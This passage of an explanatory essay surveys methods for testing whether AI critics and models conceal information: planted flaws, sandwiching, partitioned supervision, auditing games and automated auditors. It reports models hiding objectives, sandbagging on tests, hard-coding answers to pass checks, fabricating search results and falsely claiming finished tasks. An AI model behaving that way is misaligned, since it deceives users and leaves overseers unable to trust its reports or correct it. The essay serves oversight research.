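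He also thought it would be very hard for a model to hide relevant knowledge from a discriminator, since training should find any simple pattern in the model's activations that helps predict flaws. Developers can therefore use a discriminator to notice when a critic is leaving something out. But a discriminator still misses the kinds of flaws that the people who label its training data miss.

The small gap is also weak evidence about deliberate concealment, since nothing in those models' training had rewarded them for hiding anything. Leike wrote that the real difficulties would come with systems smarter than people, and that success on easier cases didn't guarantee it on harder ones. He said then that nobody had convincingly shown a language model developing a misaligned aim of its own. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that either, but it describes a model more deceptive than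 its predecessor, which makes the trend look less favourable than it did in 2022.

His strongest argument is that developers only need an assistant that helps them make progress on alignment research, even if it doesn't reveal everything. It can leave out some flaws if people have other ways to find them, and people can throw away any work they can't evaluate rigorously. Such an assistant also wouldn't need internet access, lasting memory or long-term goals, so developers could add safeguards that a commercial product couldn't have.

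Leike's essay discusses an objection from researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is pessimistic about current approaches. They believe that good alignment research requires a general ability to plan towards goals, so any system able to do it would already be too dangerous to run. Leike answers that much weaker systems can help, such as a model that proves theorems. A simple program can check each proof, so people can trust a proof that passes, whatever the model's aims. This is convincing for formal mathematics, but most judgements about whether a model is safe can't be checked this way.

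One reader commented on the essay that debate and recursive reward modelling might help people align AI systems, but that if this work always lags behind the systems' other abilities, people will eventually have a system too powerful to control. Another commenter, who had written a paper arguing that advanced AI is uncontrollable, agreed with many of the difficulties Leike listed but said he was "struggling to find any evidence of sufficient progress". The disagreement is largely about whether assistants will improve fast enough, and showing that they help today would not settle it.

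Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, took a more demanding approach and asked what developers would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In this one, debate training helps to make a system honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, the case needs debate to provide a reward that developers can trust, and it also makes assumptions about three other matters:

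- **Convergence:** whether training settles on the behaviour that the reward favours.
- **Exploration:** whether models try enough different behaviour in training for the reward to work on it.
- **Obfuscated arguments:** whether debaters can win with errors that nobody can locate.

If a critic never disclosed a certain kind of flaw during training, that would be a failure of exploration. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers will need much better techniques before they can rely on it.

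*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to prevent harm, whereas AI researchers have tended to use one to justify a finished system. This difference matters for an assistance model because each time developers retrain it or the supervised model, the two could start to share errors or aims, and evidence about the earlier pair might no longer apply.

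## How can anyone test whether important information is still concealed?

When a critic reports no flaw in an output, there may be none, the critic may have missed one, or it may have detected one and left it out. The supervisor gets the same report in all three cases.

A critic's silence about an output is more reassuring if the critic reports most of the flaws that exist. Suppose that 30% of outputs have a serious flaw and that the critic never objects to a sound one. If the critic flags 80% of the flawed outputs, an output it passes still has an 8% chance of being flawed. If it flags only 15% of them, the chance is 27%, barely below the original 30%. The supervisor can't work out how many flawed outputs the critic misses from its reports alone, so testers need another way to find out which outputs are flawed.

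| Test | Where the truth comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Testers insert the flaws themselves | The share of inserted flaws that the assistant reports |
| Sandwiching | Experts know the answers | How close non-experts with an assistant come to experts |
| Partitioned supervision | Each expert can rule out answers in one field | How often a model is right on questions that no single expert can answer |
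| Auditing games | One team trains a secret into a model | How often another team finds it |

The first three tests can show that the model didn't report something, but not whether it missed or withheld it. In an auditing game, testers can check beforehand that the model has the information.

### Estimating missed flaws from planted ones

Suppose testers plant 100 flaws in a set of outputs. The assistant reports 45 of them, the same share that assisted contractors found in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues. It also reports 90 natural flaws, which people confirm. If it finds natural flaws at the same rate as planted ones, then

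total natural flaws = natural flaws reported / share of planted flaws reported = 90 / 0.45 = 200

and it has missed 110. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing marked fish and checking what share of them turn up in the next catch.

With only 100 planted flaws, the assistant's true detection rate could easily be anywhere between 35% and 55%, which would mean a total of between about 160 and 260 natural flaws. Planting more flaws would narrow that range, but the estimate would still be wrong if the assistant finds planted and natural flaws at different rates. If it finds only 15% of natural flaws, the 90 it reported came from a total of 600, and it missed 510.

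The estimate can also be too high. The bugs that contractors planted to train CriticGPT were harder to spot than ChatGPT's own mistakes, so a critic's score on them could understate how well it finds natural flaws.

A worse problem arises when developers train the supervised model on verdicts that the assistant has influenced. Suppose the outputs contain 100 each of two kinds of natural flaw, and the assistant reports 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, or 90 flaws in total. Training then penalises the first kind much more often. Suppose the model still produces 200 flaws afterwards, but now 20 are of the first kind and 180 are of the second. The assistant reports 16 of the first and 18 of the second, or 34 in total. It still finds 45 of the 100 planted flaws, because the testers plant the same ones as before. The formula therefore gives 34 / 0.45, or about 76 natural flaws, so training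 appears to have removed 124 even though the outputs still contain 200.

Testers could update the planted flaws by copying real ones that the assistant did not report and somebody found later, but this leaves out flaws that nobody has found. An assistant might also recognise planted flaws as a test, report them all and say nothing about the natural ones. A low score on planted flaws is therefore a good reason not to rely on an assistant, while a high score is much weaker evidence that it reports everything it notices.

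### Scoring non-experts against experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to a model that is better at a task than one group of people and worse than another. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Clinicians would then judge how well the untrained group had done.

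Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts question or retrain the model until they are confident that it does the task reliably, and the experts then check whether that confidence was justified. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because when a model knows more than anyone, there will be no experts who can do this check.

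Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which people could question the model only through chat. The participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from MMLU, which covers specialised exam subjects, or from QuALITY, which asks about stories. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little to read the whole story.

| Who answered | Correct on MMLU | Correct on QuALITY |
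|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, using the best of the methods tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four non-experts with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimates from earlier research) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model's help closed a little over half the gap between individual non-experts and experts on MMLU, and a little under two thirds of it on QuALITY. The rest of the gap comes from information that the model didn't have, that people failed to get from it, or that they heard and didn't believe.

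The participants' overconfidence is more worrying. On 84 of the MMLU questions, the four people's combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A supervisor would have had no reason to recheck the 16 or so wrong ones. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible and they knew too little to object.

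The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues did this to encourage people to try different strategies, but it removes the hardest part of the problem, knowing when a method has become reliable. They also used existing answer keys instead of experts. On each task, they left out one of the five participants, who did far better without help than the others. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help.

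Even a full version of the test would reveal concealed information only if the experts already had it. The test can show that a method works on tasks people can check, which is useful evidence about harder tasks, but the model might behave differently on those.

### When no expert knows the whole answer

Some questions cross so many fields that nobody can answer them, but specialists may still be able to rule out particular answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from these partial judgements.

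Suppose a patient has one of four illnesses, each belonging to a different medical specialty. Testers pick one of the four specialists at random and ask only whether the patient has the illness in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the testers have the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the testers can rule out one of the three wrong answers, each equally likely. So if the model chose a wrong answer, a no has a one-in-three chance of ruling it out.

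Suppose this happens in 10% of the cases where the specialist says no. Since only a third of the model's errors come to light this way, the model must be wrong about 30% of the time. In general, if each question has K options and the model avoids the ruled-out option in a share q of cases, then

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

which here gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Partial judgements contain less information than full answers, so testers need more of them. If a model has accuracy A and there are K options, testers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial judgements to match the precision of a given number of full answers. That is 3.9 times as many in this example, and 12.4 times with ten options.

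This method could put a lower limit on how many wrong answers a critic has failed to report. If the model is wrong on 30% of the questions and the critic objects to only 10% of its answers, the critic must have failed to report errors in at least 20%, even if all its objections are right. Testers could work this out without knowing the correct answers, but they couldn't tell which of the remaining answers are wrong or whether the critic knew.

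The method requires a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is correct, and specialists who can reliably judge the options in their own fields. A long program or a research plan has no such list. A flaw may also arise only from the way two fields interact, and the specialists in both fields might miss it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret and another team investigates the model without knowing the secret. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

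That game had no innocent models, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would wrongly accuse one. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere included some in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example so that developers underestimate how dangerous a model is. In the main game, the auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging. Two were, and the other three had only harmless quirks, such as switching languages.

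1. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activations. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three innocent ones, so they were right about only one model in five.
2. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but were still right about only two of the five, fewer than they could expect from tossing a coin.

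Training was still useful, because a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it. Similar training might work on a critic that withholds flaws, but someone would first have to supply a correct critique of the kind it withholds.

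One group of auditors and a handful of models can't provide a reliable success rate. The opposing team was also trying to defeat the auditors, which may have made its models harder to catch than ones that learn to sandbag by accident. These models had learned to sandbag directly, whereas models that first reason in writing about whether to sandbag might reveal it in that reasoning.

### Automated auditors

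AI auditors can play the same game repeatedly because they can start each attempt without knowing the secret, whereas human auditors know it after the first attempt. Researchers can therefore measure how often AI auditors succeed and which tools help them. These auditors are a kind of assistance model, but they help people judge another model as a whole instead of a single output.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three auditing agents. The first, an investigator, looks for hidden goals by talking to the model, analysing data and using tools that read the model's activations. On its own, it solved the game devised by Marks and colleagues 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When many investigators worked in parallel and another layer of the system combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.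 The second agent builds tests for a behaviour that researchers specify, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but people had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

These rates help people interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose people put the chance that a model has a hidden goal at 20%. If an audit would find such a goal 42% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers their estimate to about 13%. If the audit would find the goal only 13% of the time, their estimate falls only to about 18%. Both success rates may be too high for a new model, because Anthropic tested the investigator on the same game used to develop it.

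*AuditBench* tests whether an AI investigator can identify hidden behaviours in 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into models using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

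The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The most helpful tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. But the result depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The same tool reached 86.6% on models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confessions. On models trained on conversations with the stronger method, the investigator averaged only 22.2% across all the sets of tools, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

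The investigator's success also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Using conversation alone, it recognised in 60 of 64 runs that a model cared strongly about animal welfare and withheld information from users who might harm animals. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it identified the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs. Repeating an audit adds little if the auditor almost always overlooks the same behaviour.

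Uncovering evidence was not enough either. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. A tool for reading activations showed concepts related to programming competitions, but the investigators usually asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating. Similarly, a supervisor can read a correct critique and still approve the answer.

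Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a model that has none. Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that this could be a serious weakness.

### Do trained-in secrets resemble real ones?

Researchers can score an auditor only if they know what the model is hiding, and the easiest way to know is to plant the secret themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), three families of models each used a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller model, standing in for a supervisor less capable than the model it was checking.

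The auditor discovered the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time when it could have a model continue text that someone else had begun. This worked much less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word. Reading the models' activations also helped, but less. A model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using the secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of it.

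Being told what kind of secret to look for helped the auditor considerably, and for gender it had only two options. The training method also affected the results. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of the three families on little besides their secret. This left unusually clear traces in the activations and made the tools for reading them look unrealistically effective on the secret word. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

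Secrets that develop over a long and varied course of training may be spread more widely through a model, which would make them harder to find than the secrets in these games. But they could also be easier to find, because developers don't usually train a model specifically to resist an auditor, as the researchers did here. The games alone can't show whether their success rates are too high or too low for secrets that develop in ordinary training.

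*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Chinese companies had trained to censor political topics, instead of models with secrets planted by researchers. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally answer truthfully, so they must have some of the correct information. Developers trained in this concealment too, so it did not arise on its own, but their purpose was not to create a test.

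The researchers asked 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts obtained from an uncensored model. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen3 model's answers included 26% of the facts. After the model was trained on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, its answers included 73%. The training contained none of the facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Some techniques seemed to work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty, and even training on ordinary conversations made the answers more truthful.

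No technique removed all the false answers. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation had worked well on two of the three kinds of implanted secret, but here it made the answers less honest. Techniques that work against implanted secrets may therefore not work on other models.

Casademunt and colleagues also found a way to tell whether a model is withholding information or lacks it. They showed the Qwen3 models their own answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models identified false answers almost as well as the uncensored model did. If a model can tell that its own answer is false, ignorance can't explain why it gave that answer. Asking the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable, because it confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

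Probes also detected many of the censored answers. The researchers trained these probes on pairs of conversations about subjects unrelated to the censored answers. In each pair, the model made the same statement, but the user asked for accurate information in one conversation and false information in the other. A probe had done little better than guessing on the models that learned unintended sophistry. One would expect this difference if the censored models represented the truth and the others often didn't.

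Developers could test a critic the same way, by asking it to judge an output it had already passed, without mentioning the earlier verdict. This would catch a concealed flaw only if the critic acknowledged it the second time. The censorship study has a similar limit, because the researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. The test would therefore have left out any information that the models always concealed.

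### How developers use these audits

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic audited it for hidden goals, flattery and pretending to share its developers' aims. Anthropic's conversation agent found several of the behaviours that the company later described in the model's system card, the safety document published with it. Anthropic also began testing later models with tests that its evaluation agent wrote.

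Audits of this kind have found models hiding things without being trained to. According to Casademunt and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an early version that made up a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify. They also cite an investigation of OpenAI's o3 by Transluce, a research organisation, which found before the model's release that it claimed to have completed tasks it had not done.

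In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's leading public models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's results taught it about limitations in its own models, and that evaluating OpenAI's models helped it improve its tools. An outside company may look for problems that a developer hasn't thought of, though the two companies' models may still share many errors.

Anthropic treats it as an open question whether its audit of Claude Opus 4 caught everything, and asks how anyone could rule out serious problems that an audit missed. It proposes auditing games, which test whether auditors can find behaviours deliberately implanted in a model, but warns that these may not be representative of behaviours in real models. Nobody can tell from the problems developers have found how many others the same tests missed.
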